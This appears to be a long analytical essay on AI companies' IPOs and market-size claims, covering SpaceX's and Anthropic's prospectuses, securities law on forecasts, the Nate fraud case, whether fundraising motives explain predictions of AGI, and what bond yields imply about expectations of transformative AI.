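SpaceX says it based its AI estimates partly on outside projections of data-centre demand, including one from the research institute RAND, and partly on its own assumptions about usage and prices. Cape Fear tried to reproduce the $2.4 trillion estimate for infrastructure. RAND's projection implies about 235 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2030. If AI uses 70% of that and each chip needs 1.3 kilowatts, that would power about 126.5 million chips. Renting them all out for 80% of the year at $3.33 an hour each, the typical 2025 price of an Nvidia H100, would bring in $2.95 trillion. This is somewhat more than SpaceX's figure, so SpaceX must have used slightly different inputs.

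The reconstruction applies 2025 rents to the number of chips expected in 2030. Rents had already fallen from about $8 an hour in early 2023. Cape Fear calculates that if they fell to $1.75, the infrastructure market would be about half as large. For consumer subscriptions, Cape Fear gets close to SpaceX's figure by assuming that all 5.5 billion people over the age of ten outside China and Russia pay nearly $12 a month.

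The $22.7 trillion matters most, and its origin is less clear. Cape Fear traces it to a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, which is among the sources SpaceX lists. According to Cape Fear, that report puts the entire digital economy at about $22.7 trillion, including online shopping, telecommunications, card payments and streaming. If SpaceX used that figure, it counted consumer purchases, such as shoes bought online, as money a business might spend on AI. But the link is an inference from matching numbers, and it is weakened by SpaceX's statement that it left out China and Russia, since Cape Fear describes the digital-economy estimate as global.

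Cape Fear cites forecasts of $1.1–1.4 trillion for all business software in 2030, and SpaceX's number is 16 to 20 times as large. SpaceX also attached no year to its total. Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, was less critical. He called such figures "notoriously optimistic" but thought that a company with rockets, satellites, a social network and a huge AI training cluster could not easily be dismissed.

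In the same filing, SpaceX describes AI "not as a substitute for human minds" but as an amplifier of human ingenuity, which doesn't fit well with a market of $22.7 trillion. Companies buy amplifiers out of their budgets for tools, and those budgets are nowhere near that large. To spend that much, equal to about 19% of the world's output, businesses would have to stop paying a great many people or produce far more than they do now. SpaceX may expect them to produce more. It also writes that AI systems "will likely surpass unaided human cognition", but doesn't give a date.

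Almost any valuation looks modest next to a huge market. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* reports that SpaceX reached a valuation of $1.77 trillion. At a 30% margin and 20 times earnings, that valuation requires $295 billion in annual revenue. This is only 1% of SpaceX's claimed market, which sounds achievable, but it is also 16 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue. The comparison with revenue is more useful because SpaceX's accountants had to document that figure, whereas the company chose the size of its market.

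### Counting wages as revenue

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its addressable market exceeded $30 trillion. Anthropic reportedly based the estimate on all the work that AI models could do, whereas a software company would usually base it on what customers spend on software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, quotes the venture investor Alex Brunicki's explanation that if Claude does a piece of work from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". The $30 trillion figure comes from a press report about a planned pitch, not from Anthropic's prospectus, which the company published two months later.

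Thirty trillion dollars is a large but not ridiculous estimate of what people earn for work that AI might eventually do. The newsletter editor Fred Hickey called the number absurd because the whole American economy produces about $32.5 trillion a year, but Anthropic sells worldwide. World output is about $120 trillion a year, and roughly half of that goes to workers.

It is a mistake to treat those wages as possible revenue, since employers switch to AI mainly because it costs less. If AI did $30 trillion worth of work at a tenth of the price, AI sellers worldwide would collect $3 trillion in total, and the other $27 trillion would go to customers through lower prices or to employers as profit. Competition reduces the sellers' share further. Brunicki himself warned that businesses might choose specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems.

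An addressable market is also not a forecast in the sense used here, because it has no date or probability and no result could count against it. In 2019 Uber claimed a $6 trillion market by counting the mileage of all the world's private cars and public transport. Its 2024 revenue was about $44 billion, less than 1% of that. This doesn't show that the estimate failed, because Uber never said how much of the market it would win or when.

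Still, an inflated market figure doesn't show that the shares are a bad buy. People who bought Uber at its offer price of $45 and held until the end of 2024 gained about a third, although a fund tracking the American stock market would have roughly doubled their money.

Brunicki expects professional investors to treat Anthropic's $30 trillion figure as something like a mission statement and to build their own forecasts from its contracts and products. He thinks retail investors are more likely to take the number literally. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO* that 20% of the offering was for retail investors.

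### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Parekh counts 335 pages, 94 of them about risks (*Anthropic's S-1*, 2026). The company had much more revenue than most businesses that raise money on promises about the distant future.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | |
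| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Loss of $693 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 alone | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Loss of $567 million |

The third-quarter figures come from an amended filing on 2 November, which Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for the return to a loss. Revenue grew by about 47% in three months, a rate few companies reach, after more than doubling in the previous three months. Anthropic warned investors to expect slower growth, possibly much slower.

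Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 drew the most attention. About $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that lenders could convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. In the same six months, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

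Anthropic is unusually explicit about its aims. The opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) give its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its board must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and a company that the founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. A buyer of ordinary shares therefore cannot assume that Anthropic will always choose the more profitable course, and has little power to make it do so.

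Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He found only brief mentions in the filing of the danger that AI could destroy humanity, and thought that Anthropic downplayed both this danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Amodei's essays discuss these risks at much greater length.

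Mowshowitz describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. So the plan depends on automating AI research, which Anthropic could do while people kept doing most other jobs.

### Thirteen years of revenue, already promised

Anthropic's purchase commitments may be the strongest evidence of what it expects. The October filing listed roughly $800 billion of commitments to suppliers of computing power, including about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's chips through the chip company Broadcom and about $115 billion with Google's cloud business. Fortune put the total future spending commitments in the November amendment at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need 13 years to take in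 that much revenue.

In the second quarter, Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, it would need roughly $186 billion a year in revenue to pay the $895 billion evenly over ten years, or roughly $373 billion a year to pay it over five. According to Nolan, Anthropic reportedly hopes to sell almost $200 billion a year by 2030, which is near the lower figure.

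These commitments are better evidence than a speech, because the company will owe the money even if customers don't come. But some are more binding than others. SpaceX's prospectus shows that Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, but after the first three months, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

That contract also connects the two companies' valuations. At $15 billion a year, it is worth nearly five times everything SpaceX's AI business earned in 2025. If demand from Anthropic's customers fell short of its expectations and it cancelled the contract, SpaceX would lose much of its AI revenue too. An investor who owned shares in both companies as separate bets on AI would be less diversified than they thought. Parekh reports that suppliers in the AI chip business also planned to invest in Anthropic, buying $26 billion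 of its shares in the offering.

### What a $1.5 trillion price requires

In May 2026 private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to the research firm Sacra. Early talk of a public offering valued the company at around $2 trillion, but that figure later fell. On 10 November Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was evidently strong, because eight days later Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million, worth about $81 billion in total. It expected trading to begin on Nasdaq the next day. At that price the company was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

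If Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no more shares, it must be worth about $3.9 trillion in ten years to give buyers a 10% annual return. At a 30% profit margin and a valuation of 20 times earnings, it would need revenue of about $650 billion a year, compared with an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue would have to grow by about 25% a year for a decade. Amazon's revenue grew slightly faster than that between 2010 and 2020, but it started from $34 billion.

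Revenue of $650 billion is 1.3% of a $50 trillion wage bill. How much human work AI would have to do to produce it depends on how cheap AI is and how much of the market Anthropic keeps:

| AI's price compared with the wages it replaces | Anthropic's share of AI revenue | Share of today's paid work that AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| One half | One half | 5% |
| One fifth | One third | 19% |
| One tenth | One fifth | 65% |
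| One twentieth | One fifth | 130% |

In the first two cases, AI does a good deal of work, but nowhere near all of it. The last case is impossible because Anthropic wouldn't earn enough even if AI took over every job on Earth. Cheap AI and strong competition are good for customers, but they make the share price harder to justify. If machines did everything for almost nothing, the shareholders of the company that built them could therefore do poorly.

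The table assumes that all of Anthropic's revenue comes from replacing work people do now. If customers also paid for work that nobody does today, such as checking every line of a hospital's records every night, AI would need to replace less existing work. The table also assumes that success is certain. An investor who thought there was an even chance of success, and that the stock would otherwise be worthless, would need twice the revenue if the company succeeded, which would double the share of work in each row.

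The valuation is easier to justify for buyers who are more patient or more optimistic. If Anthropic reached its reported target of $200 billion in sales in late 2030, it would have $60 billion in profit. A buyer who wanted a 10% annual return would then need the market to value the company at about 37 times earnings. Investors pay such multiples for companies that are still growing fast, so the price at that point would depend on how much growth they expected in the 2030s.

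In *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026), written when the reported valuation was still $2 trillion, Cape Fear Advisors assumed that after next year Anthropic would grow its revenue as fast as Alphabet, Google's parent company, did in its best decade. If next year's revenue were about $82 billion, buyers at that valuation would earn 2.2–4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on American government bonds. If it were $193 billion, they would earn 11.4–13.9%. At $1.5 trillion, each return would be about three percentage points a year higher, which puts the lower-revenue case between 5% and 8%.

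So the offer price made sense only if Anthropic became one of the largest companies in history. It did not require AI to do everything people can do, or even most of it. SpaceX's figures lead to a similar conclusion, since the $295 billion of revenue that would support its price is about 0.6% of the same wage bill. Investors may be paying extra for a small chance of full automation, but nobody can tell how much, because a profitable business in coding and office work could account for the whole price.

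### Fact, opinion, forecast and sales talk

American law treats statements in a prospectus differently depending on their kind. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over an untrue statement of an important fact in its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, reviews these filings but does not vouch for them, and SpaceX and Anthropic must both state on the cover that claiming it does is a crime.

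SpaceX's prospectus contains examples of four kinds of statement:

| Kind | Example | What a buyer generally has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025 | That it was wrong in a way that matters to investors |
| Opinion | SpaceX "believes" its market is the largest in history | That SpaceX did not believe it, or misled buyers about its basis |
| Forward-looking statement | AI satellites in orbit "as early as 2028" | That it was misleading when made, despite the warnings around it |
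| Sales talk | Musk is "one of the great visionaries of our generation" | Courts usually reject such claims, because no reasonable investor relies on them |

The Supreme Court set the rule on opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). An honest opinion that turns out to be wrong is not an untrue statement of fact. But a company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, if the opinion contains a false fact, or if the company leaves out something about how it reached the opinion that would make a reasonable investor see it differently. A buyer who sued over the $28.5 trillion figure could not win merely because SpaceX's AI business stayed small. The buyer might have a case if, for example, SpaceX's own analysts had told the company that most of the figure was online shopping and it had not disclosed this.

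Puffery is the legal term for sales talk too vague or boastful for anyone to rely on. A statement such as "our AI will transform the world" would probably count as puffery. Courts decide case by case, and a vague phrase can become grounds for a lawsuit if the company uses it to hide a specific problem it knows about.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts special protection in private lawsuits. A company that already reports to the SEC is generally not liable for a forward-looking statement if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. If the warnings are missing or inadequate, investors must still prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Congress hoped that companies would share their expectations more freely if they did not fear a lawsuit over every missed target.

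The Act's protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. At that point, buyers have no record of the company's past forecasts to judge it by, and the company has the most to gain from exaggeration. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic could rely on this protection for its prospectus. If Musk predicts the same satellites on a call with investors a year later, with the proper warnings, he will have more legal protection than the prospectus did.

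Companies going public still have some defence under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which courts developed before 1995. Under this doctrine, specific warnings next to a forecast can make it unreasonable for an investor to rely on the forecast alone. This helps to explain why SpaceX boasts of its market in one part of the prospectus and elsewhere cautions investors "not to give undue weight" to such information. The company lists inaccurate market estimates among its risks and says that some of the technologies its plans require do not exist. Its bylaws also send certain shareholder disputes to arbitration, which it admits could limit investors' ability to pursue claims.

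These rules reward vagueness. A company that describes all work as its addressable market gives no date, share or probability. If it said instead that its AI would do 30% of all accounting work by 2029 and earn it $80 billion, anyone could check the forecast and lawyers could quote it in court. The details that would make the claim testable would also expose the company to a lawsuit, so a prospectus is unlikely to contain many of them.

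### Nate and the workers behind the app

Claims about what AI does now are much riskier to make than forecasts. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a start-up called Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him. Nate's shopping app was supposed to complete a purchase at any online shop with a single tap. According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that AI did this without human intervention, except in unusual cases where it failed. He raised more than $40 million.

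Prosecutors allege that the true rate of automation was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand, and Saniger allegedly hid this from investors and most of his employees. Nate ran out of money in early 2023, and its investors lost almost everything. Nate was private, so the case did not involve a prospectus, but securities fraud law also applies to private share sales.

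If the allegations are true, Nate's investors were wrong about the profit margin as well as the technology. Investors who thought they were buying a software company with a 30% margin were funding a call centre, which has to pay someone to handle each purchase. Working software can handle another purchase for almost nothing.

The charges concern what Saniger said Nate's technology could already do. If he had told the same investors that AI would one day do all the world's shopping, prosecutors would have found it very hard to show that he was lying.

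## Whether the need to raise money explains the claim

Many critics think AI developers say AI will do everything people can do because the claim attracts capital, and that they would not say it otherwise. The second part is what makes this an accusation, because a claim can attract money and still be sincere. A surgeon earns more by operating, but may still recommend an operation that the patient needs.

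A milder version of the thesis is that developers believe the claim, but the need to raise money leads them to repeat it more often and name an earlier date. This version could be true even if the strict one is false.

### How promises attract money

Sociologists have studied technological promises since the early 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Harro van Lente, one of its founders, described in 1993 how a promise turns into an obligation. Engineers tell funders what a technology will do, the funders pay, and the engineers have to deliver or explain why they can't. In a 2006 review of the field, Mads Borup and three colleagues argued that people use shared expectations to win money and allies, and to coordinate work on things that do not exist yet.

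The sociologist Jens Beckert applied a similar idea to the economy in 2016. Nobody can calculate the return on an invention that has no precedent, so investors choose a story about the future and act as if it were true. Beckert calls these stories "fictional expectations", meaning that nobody can yet know whether they are true, not that they are false.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses this work to explain investment in AGI. Ordinary hype is about a product and fades when the product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified time, so a disappointing product does not end it. Vagueness helps to keep investment coming because nobody has settled what "general" means, so someone hoping for cheaper call centres and someone hoping for a cure for cancer can both invest in the same company. If one use fails, the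 developer can talk about another, whereas a company that had promised only a new kind of insulin would find it hard to recover. Leaving the date open also lets a developer call for money urgently without having to show results soon.

This is a good account of how a vague promise survives, but it is weak evidence of why people make one. The paper treats predictions of paradise and extinction, and of near and distant dates, as parts of deep hype, so it is hard to think of anything a developer could say about AGI that would count against the theory. The paper also describes AGI as "not technically feasible", which is the point in dispute. It asserts that changing timelines "often reflect funding cycles" without comparing the dates of predictions with the dates of funding rounds. Its chronology is not always reliable either, since it places an open letter of March 2023 six days after a Senate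 hearing held that May.

The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted by Willison (2025), says AI companies promise investors that employers will replace workers with AI, keep half of each worker's salary and "give the other half to the AI company". An AI company would then receive $30,000 a year for replacing someone who earned $60,000. Doctorow is right that a pitch based on the world's wages implies something like this, although competition between AI companies would probably reduce their share.

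In *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"*, Doctorow extends the argument to companies that already have plenty of money. He thinks monopolists that have saturated their markets are desperate to convince investors that they can keep growing.

*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that many AI researchers also regard the claims as marketing. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt said businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thought warnings about AI's dangers were part of the pitch, because a company that calls AI too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes everyone dependent on it. Barfield also cites a survey in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey gives a reason to doubt the claim, but it doesn't show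 why developers make it.

### Do the claims follow the money?

If developers make the claim to raise money, it should grow stronger before they raise funds and be weaker at companies that don't need to raise any. Belsunces Gonçalves collected the pre-2026 statements in this table.

| Date | Statement | Money at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind: 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | DeepMind was a small start-up, which Google bought in 2014 |
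| September 2024 | Altman: superintelligence perhaps "a few thousand days" away | OpenAI raised $6.6 billion the next month |
| January 2025 | Altman: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion about three months later |
| June 2025 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind: AGI "will begin to happen in 2030" | Google had large advertising profits |
| Early 2026 | Suleyman: most white-collar work automated within 12 to 18 months | Microsoft had large software profits |
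| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki: "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want" | OpenAI filed for a share sale the same day |

Altman's statements of 2024 and 2025 fit the thesis, but they are weak evidence for it because OpenAI raises money so often. If a company raises money every six months, half the dates in a year fall within the three months before a funding round. A proper test would be to collect everything a speaker said about AGI over several years and have someone rate the strength of each statement without knowing its date. If the thesis is right, the strongest statements should cluster before funding rounds.

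OpenAI softened its wording in June 2026 while preparing for what could have been its largest sale of shares, which goes against the simple prediction that claims become stronger before a sale. Critics can reply that a public offering has a different audience, including voters, regulators and small investors, many of whom fear for their own jobs, and that securities law makes a bold forecast riskier at that moment. Altman and Pachocki also kept the goal of an automated AI researcher, which could still excite investors. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the thesis, because either stronger or softer claims before a sale would then fit it.

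Later events are a slightly better test of whether OpenAI softened its wording only for the share sale. By September, Altman was calling a stock-market listing "ill-advised" (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). If the sale had been the only reason, the bolder claims should have returned. Instead, in November the company proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. This suggests that Altman's change of tone was at least partly sincere, though OpenAI may still want to go public later.

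The comparison between rich and poor companies doesn't favour the thesis either. Suleyman's prediction was among the boldest anyone made, and he works for Microsoft, one of the most profitable companies in the world. Doctorow's extension can explain this, since Microsoft also wants a high share price and sells AI to offices. But if every company with shareholders has the motive, comparing those companies can't show whether the motive matters. Rich companies are also starting to need outside money. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center podcast interview, the economist mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion, which he believes was the largest investment-grade bond in history.

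### People with nothing to sell

People made the claim long before anyone could buy shares in an AI developer. In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work people can do within twenty years. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would design ever better machines. Simon was a professor, and neither man had a start-up to fund. Academics do compete for grants, so they had some of the same motive, but the sums were tiny compared with what AI developers raise.

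The founders' early views are the most direct evidence of what developers would say if they didn't need to raise money. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Legg's forecast is weaker evidence, because DeepMind was about a year old and needed investors when he made it. But he still gave a 50% chance by 2028 in a 2023 interview, long after Google had bought the company. If he had chosen the date to attract investors, it should have changed once he no longer needed them.

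Surveys show that the belief is common among people who own no AI company. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a 2022 survey of 738 machine learning researchers, whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task was around 2059. In another survey it cites, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050, and the median economist expected it after 2070. Superforecasters, who have no particular stake in AI, have since given a median date of 2047 for AGI if it arrives this century.

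So the need for money cannot be the only reason people believe that AI will match human abilities. But company leaders tend to say it will take a few years, while most others say decades, and the milder version of the thesis predicts this gap. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University offered Barfield an innocent explanation: people who are very optimistic about today's methods are more likely to join the companies developing them. Developers' forecasts would then differ from academics' even if everybody said what they believed.

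Looking at the views of people who don't need to persuade anyone to buy shares in an AI developer helps to separate the two explanations. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he still warns that it may surpass people and escape their control. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has spent most of his career at a university and gives similar warnings. Neither is wholly disinterested, since Hinton once sold a company to Google and Bengio now raises money for a non-profit that works on AI safety.

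### Warnings that might scare off buyers

Investors may not mind a company saying that its product might kill them, although a company that cared only about money would presumably not say so. In September 2026, shortly before Anthropic's expected share sale, insiders at the company said publicly that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and he said "No." Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought such warnings could even help sales, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against its risks. He said the publicity was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the series of meetings in which a company presents its shares to investors.

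According to the investor Paul Kedrosky, others feared that the warnings could prompt the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute everyone else's shares. So although a sincere person would give these warnings, a cynical one might too.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more informative. AFP's *AI doomsday warnings unlikely to slow IPOs but questions linger* (2026) reported that an employee resigned from Anthropic that month with a warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Someone who gives up a job at a company that is about to go public is probably not trying to promote its shares. Amodei's proposals for a tax on AI revenue and for government power to block dangerous models would also cost Anthropic money. They are weaker evidence of sincerity, because he loses nothing unless a government acts on them, and strict rules can protect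 a large company from smaller rivals.

### What companies do with their money

In May 2026 a Fortune headline described employment at overseas call centres as "still skyrocketing". The companies doing that hiring evidently did not base their plans on Suleyman's forecast that AI would take over most office work within 18 months. If they had, they would have had little reason to train new staff.

Hiring by AI developers themselves is less informative. A company that expects to automate its research in 2028 can still gain from an engineer it hires in 2026, because the engineer's work may pay for itself within months.

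Spending on computing is much better evidence, because it commits a company for years and executives who only wanted to impress investors could do so for less money. Anthropic has promised suppliers about 13 years' worth of its current revenue. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* gives estimates of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027, or about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States.

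But this shows only that executives expect high demand for AI. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the investment makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. To match the range of industry forecasts, they add a two-year period with a 50% chance each year of another rise of the same size. If at most one rise happens each year, there is a 25% chance of no further rise and a 25% chance of two, which would bring the total increase to about 20-fold (2.7³ ≈ 19.7). Executives with such uncertain expectations could reasonably build the data centres without believing that AI will do all human work.

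Selling shares can suggest some doubt. Founders who were certain that their company would be worth ten times as much in a few years would rather borrow than give away part of that gain. But Anthropic sold only about 5% of itself in November 2026, and it had practical reasons to sell then. Condon (2026) reported in *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* that borrowing had become more expensive. Demand for new shares can also fall quickly. Nearly 400 companies went public in the United States in 2021, but only 71 did the following year.

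### What interest rates imply

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test that doesn't depend on what anyone in the industry says. They argued in an online post, and later in their paper, that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in the future, or to die soon, have little reason to save. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract their money.

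A standard equation in economics, the Ramsey rule, expresses this. With a term added for the risk of extinction, it is

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. If everyone were certain of 30% growth in consumption, the rate would be 31%.

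Nobody is certain, so it matters more how a probability would affect bond yields. Suppose investors think there is a probability p that AI will bring either explosive growth or extinction within 30 years. In either case, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would be almost worthless to its owner, who would be extremely rich or dead. Investors will therefore pay only about (1 − p) times the usual price, which raises the bond's yearly yield by roughly −ln(1 − p)/30.

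| Chance of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 0.96 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

Halperin put the American 30-year real yield at 2.75% in March 2026 and said it would be far higher if markets believed what people in San Francisco believe about AI. By mid-July it was 3.05%, the highest since the government reintroduced 30-year inflation-protected bonds in 2010, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026). It had reached 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, when hardly anyone expected transformative AI.

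These figures show that bond investors are not confident of a transformation, since 90% confidence would put the yield near 10%. But investors may still see a substantial chance of one. If the yield would have been 2% without AI, a yield of 3% would match a probability of about one in four. Nobody knows what the yield would have been without AI, and other events also move it. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) links large jumps in real yields to President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and the start of the war between the United States and Iran.

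The theory behind the test is also incomplete. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. For instance, if AI's main benefit were an expensive treatment that added thirty years to people's lives, people might save more now to pay for it later. The test also concerns explosive growth or extinction rather than automation itself, so if AI could do every task but businesses took fifty years to adopt it, interest rates might hardly change.

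Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025; revised July 2026). Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In a simple version of the theory, this means that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, the opposite of what one would expect.

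In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, published in The Two Cents, Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron argue that faster growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion. Optimism about AI is therefore one of several possible explanations for falling yields.

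In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that bond yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the release of closed models, which only their developers can run. Yields rose by about as much around the release of models that anyone can download, and the combined effect was close to zero. Since the two kinds of model use similar technology, investors may have been reacting to who would profit from it. Another possibility is that the release dates coincided with other news.

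Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", tried to explain why estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in these estimates over the three days around each major AI release. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, so AI news does not explain the rise. Investors may have changed their minds about AI on other days, but there is no good evidence that AI has pushed rates up in the way Chow and colleagues predicted.

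High prices for AI shares don't contradict this. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the first version of their paper, points out that AI companies could earn large profits by replacing workers at slightly lower cost, without much effect on growth. That possibility also weakens the critics' premise that the grand claim is what attracts the capital. Singh told Peck that investors were focusing on the revenue opportunity, and Anthropic had plenty of revenue to show them. The premise is much stronger for Safe Superintelligence, which had no revenue.

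### Why motive does not settle truth

Even if attracting investors were Sutskever's only reason for telling the graduates in Toronto that AI would do everything, his argument about the brain would be just as good or bad. Motive matters when listeners have to take a speaker's word for something.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how much it matters:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × P(statement if the speaker believes it) / P(statement if not)

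To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a chief executive would announce that AGI is near with a probability of 95% if they believed it, and 80% if they did not, because the announcement helps to raise money. The announcement is only about 1.2 times as likely if the executive believes it, so a listener who began with even odds that they did should move only to about 54%. Suppose also that an employee would resign in protest with a probability of 10% if they believed that AI was about to become dangerous, and 1% if they did not. The resignation is 10 times as likely if the employee believes it, so a listener who began with even odds that they did should move to about 91%.

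A strong motive can make a statement nearly worthless as evidence, but it does not make the statement evidence of the opposite. If executives would praise their technology whatever they believed, listeners should ignore the praise and look for other evidence, rather than conclude that the technology is bad. Even a sincere speaker can be wrong, so knowing that executives believe what they say would not be enough to show that it is true.

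Motive should therefore lower trust most when outsiders cannot check a claim. Altman's statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI relied on knowledge only insiders had, and he gave no test that could have shown he was wrong. OpenAI had just as much to gain from solving the Navier–Stokes problem, but its motive is irrelevant there because a computer can check the proof. Past forecasts also help outsiders judge claims, and company leaders' recent forecasts have been only a little too optimistic.

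Critics have motives too. Doctorow set out his argument about monopolists while raising money for a book that calls AI a bubble. His fundraising is no more a reason to dismiss his argument than OpenAI's is to dismiss Altman's. The word "hype" does not always imply falsehood, either. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a think-tank report for European policymakers, found that some scholars use the word for claims without rigorous support, while others use it for a shared state of anticipation. The report concludes that real breakthroughs and speculative hype coexist.

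### Claims that help to make themselves true

A claim can also become true because investors believed it and funded the work. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published evidence that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. A developer that persuades investors can buy more computing power, train a better model and use it to persuade more investors.

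Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI developers would have a 10% chance of automating most office work if they could spend $100 billion, and a 50% chance if they could spend $2 trillion. If investors provide $100 billion when they believe the chance is 10%, and $2 trillion when they believe it is 50%, they are right in either case. They could have started with the same evidence about the technology in both cases. A developer who announced the 50% figure only to raise money might therefore turn out to have told the truth.

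Raising money can make a claim come true only if money is what the project lacks. Theranos, an American start-up, raised more than $700 million by saying it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood, but the money did not make its machines work. More computing power has repeatedly produced more capable AI, so the mechanism is much more plausible for AI. But money cannot make a church ordain a machine or an audience prefer one. It is therefore more likely to make it true that AI *can* do every task than that AI *will* do all the work.

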